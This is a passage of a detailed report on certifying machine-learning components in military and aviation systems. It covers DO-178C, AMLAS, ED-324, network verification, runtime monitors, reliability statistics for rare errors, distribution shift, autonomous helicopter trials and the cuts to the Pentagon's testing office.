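An objective is a result the developer must show, for example that the code complies with the design. At level A, someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of the 71 objectives. The Joint Services guide makes independent review optional even at its strictest level.

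DO-178C also requires engineers to write tests from the requirements before measuring how much of the code those tests cover. If some code isn't covered, the team must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. At level A, the team must also examine any machine code the compiler added that has no counterpart in the source. If engineers use a tool in place of one of the checks, they must show that the tool can be trusted for that job.

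All this effort protects mainly against code that departs from its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down as its requirements specified, but those requirements let it act on a single sensor, which was giving wrong readings. The missile criteria in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado were flawed in much the same way.

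### Why the checks lose their force on a neural network

A neural network runs on a small amount of conventional code. For each artificial neuron, the program multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces any negative total with zero. Engineers can trace, review and analyse this code, and test it to full MC/DC coverage. One image will probably be enough to achieve that coverage, since it runs every statement and sends the single "if" both ways. But replacing all the weights with random numbers would leave the coverage at 100%, even though the network would no longer recognize anything.

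Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by measuring how many neurons respond during testing. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, treat this as a way to find unusual inputs and say that it isn't strictly analogous to coverage of conventional code. Unlike a line of code, a neuron usually has no stated purpose that a test can confirm, so a tester who makes it respond still doesn't know whether it responded correctly.

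A reviewer can't trace a requirement such as "do not label a friendly jet as a missile" to particular weights in a neural network, because the answer for any one image depends on very many weights and each weight affects the answers for many images. A failure found in testing is also harder to fix than in conventional code, because the network may get different images wrong after retraining.

Engineers also learn less from spot checks of a network than from those of conventional code. If conventional code treats all speeds above a threshold the same way, one test above the threshold stands for the rest. Engineers cannot assume this of a network. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at every tested value except three isolated points. Testers would have to collect more data around those points to find where the unsafe regions begin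 and end.

### Requirements on the training data

Developers who can't trace a requirement to a weight can still trace it to the data. The best-known method for doing this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It has six stages:

1. Work out what the wider system needs from the learned component in order to be safe.
2. Turn those needs into requirements that developers can measure.
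3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and choose between candidates.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that the development team has never seen.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage the engineers write part of the component's safety case.

The second stage is harder than it looks. In the York guidance, the need to identify pedestrians near a crossing becomes a requirement to place them within five pixels of their true position and to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in every lighting condition the vehicle will meet. Someone has to justify each figure. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they write down a "semantic gap", and think a complete set of requirements is very hard to produce when the operating environment is open-ended.

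The data requirements in the third stage cover four properties:

- **Relevance.** The data must resemble what the component will meet in use. Aerial photographs don't belong in the training data for a car's camera.
- **Completeness.** The data must cover the whole range of conditions, for example every kind of light.
- **Accuracy.** The labels must be right. In one study of eye scans, the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements over the labels, where earlier they had taken a majority vote.
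- **Balance.** No important group should be too rare. The patients behind one model for predicting kidney failure were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use it for women too.

A completeness requirement for a missile classifier could call for tracks of friendly aircraft diving towards a runway with silent transponders. That requirement would have suited the Tornado case, but only if someone had anticipated the situation.

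In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, work through the example of a hypothetical network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during refuelling. The system must work in clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy mornings, sunny and cloudy afternoons) and require each to make up 25% of the images in most of the data sets. The network must also recognize two types of fighter, the F-15 and the F-16, so they require 30% of the images to show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither. A reviewer can check each figure by counting images, which resembles conventional traceability.

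The example also shows how a traceable requirement can go wrong. The engineers proposed to sort the images into the four lighting conditions by average brightness, but a cloudy morning and a cloudy afternoon can be equally bright. A data set could therefore pass the check without having the intended mix. They also found too few real images to cover the operating conditions, so they would have to generate synthetic ones. They assumed that a failure would have only minor effects, which put the network at level D, so the example doesn't show what would satisfy a certifier at level A.

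In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report the fullest public test of AMLAS. They built an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network, and wrote a complete safety case for the network. They believe they were the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively without having helped to develop it. AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though they kept the operating conditions to a minimum.

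This is good evidence that engineers outside York can follow the method. It is weaker evidence that the method makes systems safe, because the braking system ran only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images particularly limit the value of the negative examples, which contain no pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects its designers put there, while a real street has many things that might look like a person. Air defence has the same difficulty, since the objects that matter most are those that look like missiles but aren't. Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing between trained models hides important decisions, such as how many false alarms to accept for each missed pedestrian.

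*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presented York's method in a reliability engineering journal. The original guidance focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and on training that ends before the system enters service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the guidance to *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. So far, the only demonstration of this adaptation is a worked example of a delivery vehicle, but one on a physical robot is planned.

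A team using AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. If those requirements don't cover friendly aircraft with broken transponders, the team can complete all six stages, document them well, and still produce a dangerous network.

### The aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983

AMLAS is guidance that no regulator has to accept. For civil aviation, EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are jointly writing a standard for learned components, ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

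Nobody can certify anything to ED-324 yet. The joint committee began work in 2019. It released a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Since the 2025 consultation draft, the title has also changed from a "process standard" for "certification approval" of products that use AI to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. The difference may be only wording, but the new title sounds less like a set of rules that a product can pass or fail.

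Engineers draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. ED-324 uses a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers define the operating conditions, manage the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they put the trained model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. They repeat the verification because they often compress a network or run it with less precise arithmetic to fit the hardware, and the result may not behave exactly like the model they tested. DO-178C still applies to the conventional software that runs the model.

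De Cacqueray and colleagues write that the standard will at first cover only supervised learning in which training finishes before use. This scope suits a network that recognizes aircraft in images, but it excludes networks that keep learning in the field and those that learned to fly or fight by reinforcement learning. The committee plans a report on that gap for June 2027.

Even a finished ED-324 would not bind a military program in Europe, because the civil regulator has no authority over military aircraft and each country sets its own rules. Many armed forces will probably adopt it anyway, as they often do with civil standards. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military work on certifying AI lagged behind civil work, and pointed to tasks that airliners never perform, such as evasive manoeuvres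 and target identification. The later Airbus paper, which she co-authored, suggests that new military standards may have to address robustness in combat. The requirements for the refuelling network cover clouds, lighting and a boom that blocks the view, and a tanker crew can expect the receiving pilot to cooperate. But in combat, an enemy trying to fool a target recognition network will look for conditions that its developers left out.

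### Proving properties of a network

A trained network is a long formula, so a mathematical proof can show how it behaves on every input in a range, while a test shows how it behaves on only one.

Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, the height *h* of a radar track and the steepness *s* of its descent. It has two neurons:

- *a* = *h* − *s*, or zero if that is negative
- *b* = *h* + *s* − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

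The network labels a track as an aircraft if *a* − *b* is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it gives this label to every track with *h* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *s* between 0 and 0.2.

They can first work out the range of each neuron. Here *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and *b* between 0 and 0.3, so *a* − *b* might be as low as −0.1. These ranges don't show whether *a* − *b* is always positive, because the lowest *a* and the highest *b* may never occur together. They can then split the problem into two cases. If *b* is zero, *a* − *b* is *h* − *s*, which is at least 0.2. If *b* is above zero, *a* − *b* is (*h* − *s*) − (*h* + *s* − 0.5), which simplifies to 0.5 − 2*s* and is at least 0.1. The result is positive in both cases, so the property holds for every track in the range, including those that nobody tested.

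Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Proof tools can still work because they use quick estimates, like the one in the first step, to rule out most cases without examining them.

The classic example of successful verification is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its designers stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each has 300 neurons of the kind above and takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. In 2017 a team at Stanford University used a software tool to prove, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Some of the proofs took days of computing. The tool also found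 an input for which one network violated a required property. Hawkins and colleagues note that other researchers have identified whole regions of inputs in which a network for unmanned aircraft always gives the same advice.

Tools have since dealt with far bigger networks, and an annual competition for them has included image classifiers with more than 100 million weights. But the properties they check have become less useful as the networks have grown. Engineers could state a property for ACAS Xu in terms of distances and angles, whereas the usual property for an image is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers can learn little about how the network will do in rain from knowing that one image tolerates a change of 0.06 in its pixel values. Rain changes many pixels by a lot, in a pattern that is hard to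 write as a formula.

An air defence classifier that works from radar tracks would be more like ACAS Xu than a camera-based system. It might have only a few inputs, such as height, speed and angle of descent, and engineers could try to prove that it never labels a slow, level track as a missile. Such a proof would be useful, but it would not have saved the Tornado, whose path met the criteria for a missile. If a friendly aircraft and a missile can produce the same inputs, no network can label both correctly without more information.

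### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately verified program that watches a complex one and overrides it with a backup when a safety limit is reached. The complex program can then occasionally be wrong without causing an accident, provided the override happens early enough for the backup to work.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a test range. The drone is heading for the edge at 50 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 50² ÷ (2 × 5) = 250 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds 25 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 275 metres from the edge. Engineers can verify that calculation, the code that performs it and the braking manoeuvre without knowing anything about the network.

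The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors a human pilot, but the principle is the same. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system takes control and flies the escape path. The designers' strict order of priorities was to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and then to prevent collisions. Pilots would soon have switched off a monitor that interrupted normal low flying.

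By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. This is unusually strong evidence for a safety device, because the system acts only at the last moment and the flight recording shows where the aircraft was heading, leaving little doubt that it would have crashed. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed, and the terrain map doesn't include other aircraft.

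Monitoring learned components in flight is newer. In 2022 and 2023 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force let machine learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which would hardly be possible if each change needed full certification. The aircraft could take control away from the experimental software if set limits were exceeded, and safety pilots on board could switch the software off. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. The tests show that a sound outer layer of safeguards lets engineers try out software they could not certify by itself. They are weaker evidence of how well the limits would work without a pilot, because the people on board were the final safeguard.

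Both examples concern flying, where engineers can write down the limits, but they mostly can't do this for target identification. The right backup action is also less clear in air defence. Pulling up is nearly always right for an aircraft about to hit a mountain, whereas holding fire protects the aircraft if the track is friendly but may get the air defence crew killed if it is a missile.

Some monitors instead check for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The pedestrian system of Borg and colleagues includes such a check, meant to catch the confident errors described earlier. But these checks usually depend on statistics or a second learned model, so engineers can't verify them the way they would verify a stopping distance.

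### Machine-checked proofs for the surrounding code

Monitors and interlocks are conventional code, and proving such code correct has recently become much cheaper. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

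The team started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library random or malformed inputs and check for crashes. Passing such a test shows only that the library handled the inputs tried, so Claude's task was to prove that it would handle all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and establish that each will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

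Claude wrote the proofs in the language of a proof checker called Rocq, whose small core program tests every step, so nobody has to trust Claude. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explained before the project that if a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This checking matters because no person could read proofs this long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines.

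The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years to verify. DARPA later used it in an unmanned helicopter to protect the mission computer from hackers. The comparison somewhat overstates the new work's gains, because the seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification says, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. Still, the new work greatly reduces the effort required for a task that most weapon programs have never had the resources to do.

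The proofs also depend on a model of the computer, which assumes a particular type of processor, a simplified version of Linux, and a program that does one thing at a time. Weapon software often runs several tasks at once and has to meet millisecond deadlines, so engineers would need a more detailed model before they could prove much about it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying so, but Patriot's missile criteria support their argument, since a proof would have confirmed only that the computer applied those criteria correctly.

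In a weapon, proof would be most useful for short, critical pieces of logic. Engineers could prove that the firing interlock never permits a launch after a valid friendly reply, for any combination of inputs arriving in any order. The proof would fail if the brackets were missing. DO-178C already has a supplement that lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Under the Pentagon's new rules, a person has to approve AI-written changes, and a checked proof would also let that person concentrate on whether the stated property is the right one.

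For a learned component, the same tools can prove that, for any camera image, the code multiplies and adds the weights correctly and never crashes. That proof would also hold for a network with random weights, so it would not help an official judge whether the network can distinguish a jet from a missile.

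## Deciding how much testing is enough

To learn how often a network mistakes a jet for a missile, engineers have to run it on examples and count its errors. Even if it makes no errors on a few hundred examples, its true error rate could still be much higher than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier has a probability *p* of labelling a friendly aircraft as a missile each time one flies past. If the passes are independent, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean run can rule out any error rate so high that the run would have been a fluke, which by convention means a chance of less than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

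(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 300 trials without an error let testers say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To show a rate below one in a million, the general threshold for "improbable" in MIL-STD-882E, they need about three million trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials. A team that flew 100 aircraft past a radar every day would need 82 years to complete three million passes.

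*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. To show that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

The rule also limits what anyone can conclude from Patriot's successes in 2003. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles without a known failure. With so few trials 3/*n* is a poor approximation, but the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to missiles of the kind Iraq fired. The Defense Science Board noted that these were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. It still rated them somewhat demanding targets because they had a short range and the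 coalition wanted to defend large areas and intercept at high altitude.

### What one in a million meant in 2003

A system that makes an error once in a million chances can still kill people if it has millions of chances. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries, and put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each battery had one chance to misjudge each flight, there were 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million encounters. (The board's breakdown adds up to 62 batteries, which gives 2.54 million.) The true number could be lower, because many flights went nowhere near most batteries, or higher, because an aircraft could pass the same battery on its way out and again on its way back.

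The table shows what different error rates would mean over 2.46 million encounters if every error led to a shootdown:

| Error rate per encounter | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 48 million | 0.05 | 5% |

Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for every 1.2 million encounters. That rate is slightly better than one in a million, yet the shootdowns killed three men. The same two losses come to about one per 20,000 flights, so a program can make its record look 60 times better by counting encounters instead of flights. The number of encounters is also uncertain. If the average flight passed only six batteries, the rate was one in 123,000 encounters.

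Keeping the chance of any shootdown in such a war to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 48 million. To show that the system met that rate, testers would need 144 million trials without an error.

Because real missiles are rare, even a very accurate classifier can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it mislabels one friendly encounter in 100,000. Over the whole war, it would put about 25 false missiles on the screens, against nine real ones. Roughly three out of four missile symbols would be friendly aircraft, even though the classifier was right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time. An operator who had read only the test report would have good reason to trust the classifier.

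### The case against relying on tests alone

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, explains why testing can't support the strictest safety claims. It considers the usual target for an airliner's critical systems, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

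Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output, so that one team's mistake is overruled. If the versions fail independently, engineers can test each one modestly and multiply their small failure probabilities. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that measuring how often the versions fail together would take about as long as testing the whole system.

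According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees *T* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive the next 1,000 is only 50%. The person can be 95% sure only that it will survive about the next 53.

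Both papers argue that testing before such software enters service cannot show that it is as safe as the target requires, though neither argues that the software is unsafe.

### Replies from prior evidence and simulation

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people usually start with some opinion of the software. Engineers may have proved parts of the code correct or used a similar design for years. The difficulty is deciding how much of this evidence they need.

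Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a program contains no dangerous faults. To be cautious, she assumes that if it does have one, it fails once in a million trials, which is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. She then needs about 750,000 failure-free trials, instead of three million, to become 95% sure that the program fails less often than that. If she starts out only 50% sure, she needs 2.9 million, so her prior evidence barely reduces the testing she needs. Starting at 90% could be reasonable for a short firing interlock with a machine-checked proof, but not for a neural network, which nobody expects to be free of errors.

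Littlewood and John Rushby later put this kind of confidence to better use. In a 2012 paper on systems with a "possibly perfect" channel, they considered a complex program backed up by a very simple one. They showed that if the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault, engineers can multiply the two figures to get a one in a million chance that both fail on a given demand. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials of the complex program, a hundredth of the original number. This is a strong argument for simple safeguards, but the requirements have to be perfect too, so an interlock that relies on IFF replies alone would not qualify, however well its code is proved.

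Testers can also concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose engineers know that only one encounter in 10,000 involves a diving friendly aircraft with a silent transponder, and that the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest. If they test only the dangerous kind and see no errors in 300 trials, the error rate in those cases is below 1%, so the overall error rate is below one in a million. Showing this with randomly chosen encounters would take about three million trials without an error. The saving depends on the engineers being right about both how rare the dangerous encounters are and how the classifier handles the rest. Before 2003 the Army would probably have got at least one of these wrong, since it didn't expect radar interference to create false tracks.

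Simulation makes extensive testing much easier. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, then corrected the results for how rare those situations are on real roads. This sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At one second per run, a single computer can also simulate three million ordinary encounters in about 35 days.

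The resulting bound, however, covers only errors that appear in the simulator. If its programmers did not know that radars can interfere with each other, the simulator will not produce the false tracks this interference causes, even in three billion runs. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing of every combat scenario "simply not feasible", so some dependence on simulation is unavoidable. But physical tests can check the simulator only in conditions that testers can stage.

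### Test ranges and distribution shift

All this arithmetic is valid only if the trials resemble the encounters a weapon will have in use. Range flights often don't, because testers script them to be safe and repeatable and can afford only a few friendly aircraft. In 2003 the coalition flew almost 1,400 sorties a day. If Hawley is right that interference between radars caused the loss of the F/A-18, a test with one battery and one jet couldn't have reproduced that interference. DOT&E also reports gaps in the open-air ranges where the services test long-range, networked attacks.

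A change in the mix of encounters can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. For example, a classifier might mislabel one in a million ordinary aircraft and one in 100 aircraft that dive with a silent transponder. On a test range where such dives make up one encounter in a million, the overall error rate is about one in a million. In a war where they make up one in 1,000, it is about one in 91,000, or 11 times as high.

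Engineers call a difference between the conditions in training or testing and the conditions in use *distribution shift*. An experimental Air Force program for recognizing targets was a severe case. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) reports that the program learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, showing several missiles from a different angle, it was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the experiment, said the program had assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. The Air Force did not publish the data, so outsiders can't tell how many images were used to calculate the 25% figure or the 90% in the article's title.

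Researchers have published better measurements for civilian satellite images. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images taken before 2013 to recognize what a building or piece of land is used for. The networks were right 59.7% of the time on images from the same years that they had not seen, and 53.0% of the time on images from 2016 onwards. In the region where they did worst, accuracy fell much further, from 58.3% to 32.3%. Later networks that learned from many more images have scored higher on this test, but they too lose accuracy on the newer images. An army usually fights in one region, and a certifier who saw only the average would have missed most of the drop in the worst one.

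An enemy makes the statistics even harder, because he chooses the situations the system faces. A weakness that appears once in a million random trials can appear every time after he finds it. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's camera system to detect Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The network had learned what walking people look like. Another thousand hours of that footage would have improved its test score but probably left it just as easy to fool.

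### Qualifying an aircraft as if it were a pilot

To become a helicopter commander, a US Navy pilot must log a minimum number of flying hours, show competence in the procedures, and then earn the commanding officer's trust in the pilot's judgement when something unexpected happens. No squadron requires three million landings. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) proposes approving autonomous aircraft in a similar way, one task at a time.

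Costello, a naval officer, chose the task of landing a large helicopter on unprepared ground. Before such a landing, Navy and Marine pilots check six things: the site's size, slope and elevation, the wind, an escape route and the available engine power. Costello turned these checks into limits. The software may make its own decisions within them but must fall back on a known behaviour when it reaches one, much as it would under a runtime monitor. He also simulated 729 combinations of radar and infrared sensor errors to look for an objective point at which an aircraft's picture of its surroundings becomes too poor to act on.

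*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, tries the idea on flight records from a modified UH-1 helicopter. The helicopter used a laser scanner to choose its own landing spots, with a qualified pilot on board throughout. Aurora Flight Sciences had built the decision software for a Navy research demonstration. The software included four of the six checks in some form, but not elevation or power. The paper treats six scripted flights in Virginia as the developmental test, which checks a system against its contract. It treats 15 flights in the California desert, most of them in support of a Marine exercise, as the operational test.

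In Virginia, the test team put equipment cases in the landing area and drove a golf cart into it during the approach. The software avoided the cases and broke off the landing when the cart appeared. The researchers themselves set the passing requirement of 25 landings without a safety problem, and the software made 33. By the exact version of the rule of three, 25 such landings are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%, and 33 with a rate of almost 9%.

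The definition of failure also mattered. On one flight, the software chose one landing spot too close to a road and another too close to people, and the pilot took over. Both spots met every requirement in the contract, so the record for that flight shows no aborted landings.

Other problems appeared almost at once in the desert. The software treated any object taller than 11 inches as an obstacle, and the ground was full of shrubs and tumbleweed. On the first flight it accepted only two of four landing zones, though the pilot thought he could have landed in one that it rejected. Later, Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice, and the software avoided it because it classified the sandbags as obstacles. On another flight, the pilot had to land by hand to deliver water. The developers had worried most about dust, which can hide the ground from both a pilot and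 a laser, but the helicopter landed without trouble in a cloud that the pilot considered a full brownout.

Costello and colleagues report that the software made 46 landings in the desert, although their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47. They judged that none of its decisions would have been unsafe. The senior officers who qualify Navy pilots still all agreed that it couldn't make decisions now reserved for a pilot, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it for the task.

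This is good evidence for testing in varied conditions. Another 300 landings in Virginia would have lowered the bound on the failure rate to about 1%, but nobody would have learned about the sandbags. It is weaker evidence about autonomous aircraft in general, because the software was a demonstration that its makers never meant for service, and its wide safety margins caused many of the refusals. Narrower margins might have made the software more useful, but the clean safety record would not apply to a version that used them.

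Approving one task at a time helps because it limits the conditions that testers have to cover and gives them an expert's checklist to test against. The comparison with a pilot is weaker. An examiner can judge a pilot from a few dozen flights because people share much common sense, and someone who lands well among rocks will also know what a row of sandbags is for. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner has strong prior evidence about people but very little about a new program. Pilots also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program has the same faults. However, testers can combine the experience of a whole fleet if all the aircraft run the same version.

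### The cuts to the US testing office

Deciding whether trials were realistic enough takes judgement, and for major American weapons much of that judgement falls to the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. It reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress, and neither the contractor nor the program manager controls its findings, but it doesn't certify safety.

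On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. It had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found a partial recovery. The table below gives the authorized civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

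| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 is 37 short of 126, so the table presumably leaves out some posts. By January the cyber unit had recovered almost all its posts, while the land unit had recovered about a quarter.

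Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed national missile defence system, had also partly triggered the decision. Because the sources are unnamed, this is much weaker evidence than the memo.

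The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of that drop came from the Pentagon cancelling some programs and merging others, rather than from the cuts. Remaining staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, some in kinds of warfare they didn't know well. The memo also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which held the test data, and staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

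Critics worry most about weapons on the Pentagon's fast-track route for buying equipment. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Congress gave the Pentagon's testing office $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to oversee more of these weapons. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the services might be able to use the fast track to avoid some realistic testing. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that 30 people could not do all the work the law requires, in remarks that CBS News also carried.

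Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth in August 2026 to reverse the cuts. In their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), they say that by May the Pentagon had still not produced an analysis to justify the reorganization. They also point out that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

None of the critics has identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The evidence for harm is mainly warnings from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office but also know best which tests nobody is watching. A failure caused by the cuts could take years to appear. Patriot's problems identifying aircraft showed up in exercises long before they led to any deaths.

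Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, which the Pentagon said was to protect operational security. POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August. The reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version every year.

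The latest of them, from March 2026, treats AI mainly as a problem of facilities, data and skills. In its introduction, DOT&E calls for sustained investment in ways to test AI-enabled weapons and to imitate enemy systems that use AI. It also wants testers to measure the workload and frustration of people who operate AI-enabled systems, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. The introduction gives no figure for how many trials a learned component needs or how closely those trials should resemble combat.

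The office also plans to use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including the contractor's own tests, and to reduce the separation between developmental and operational testing. This would give evaluators many more trials to count. But the 33 landings in Virginia and the 46 in the desert show why they can't just add the totals. Working out which trials can be combined takes people who know the type of warfare.

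Demand for that kind of judgement is likely to grow. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. Many are unrelated to weapons, but the ones GAO examined included automatic target recognition.

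## Relying on a human operator as a safeguard

A classifier will still make some errors after testing, and programs usually plan for a person to catch them. That plan can also put the software in a less demanding control category, so it receives less scrutiny.

The lower rating is justified only if the operator would really stop a wrong engagement. Certifiers ask for evidence that a mechanical interlock works, and they can ask for similar evidence about a person:

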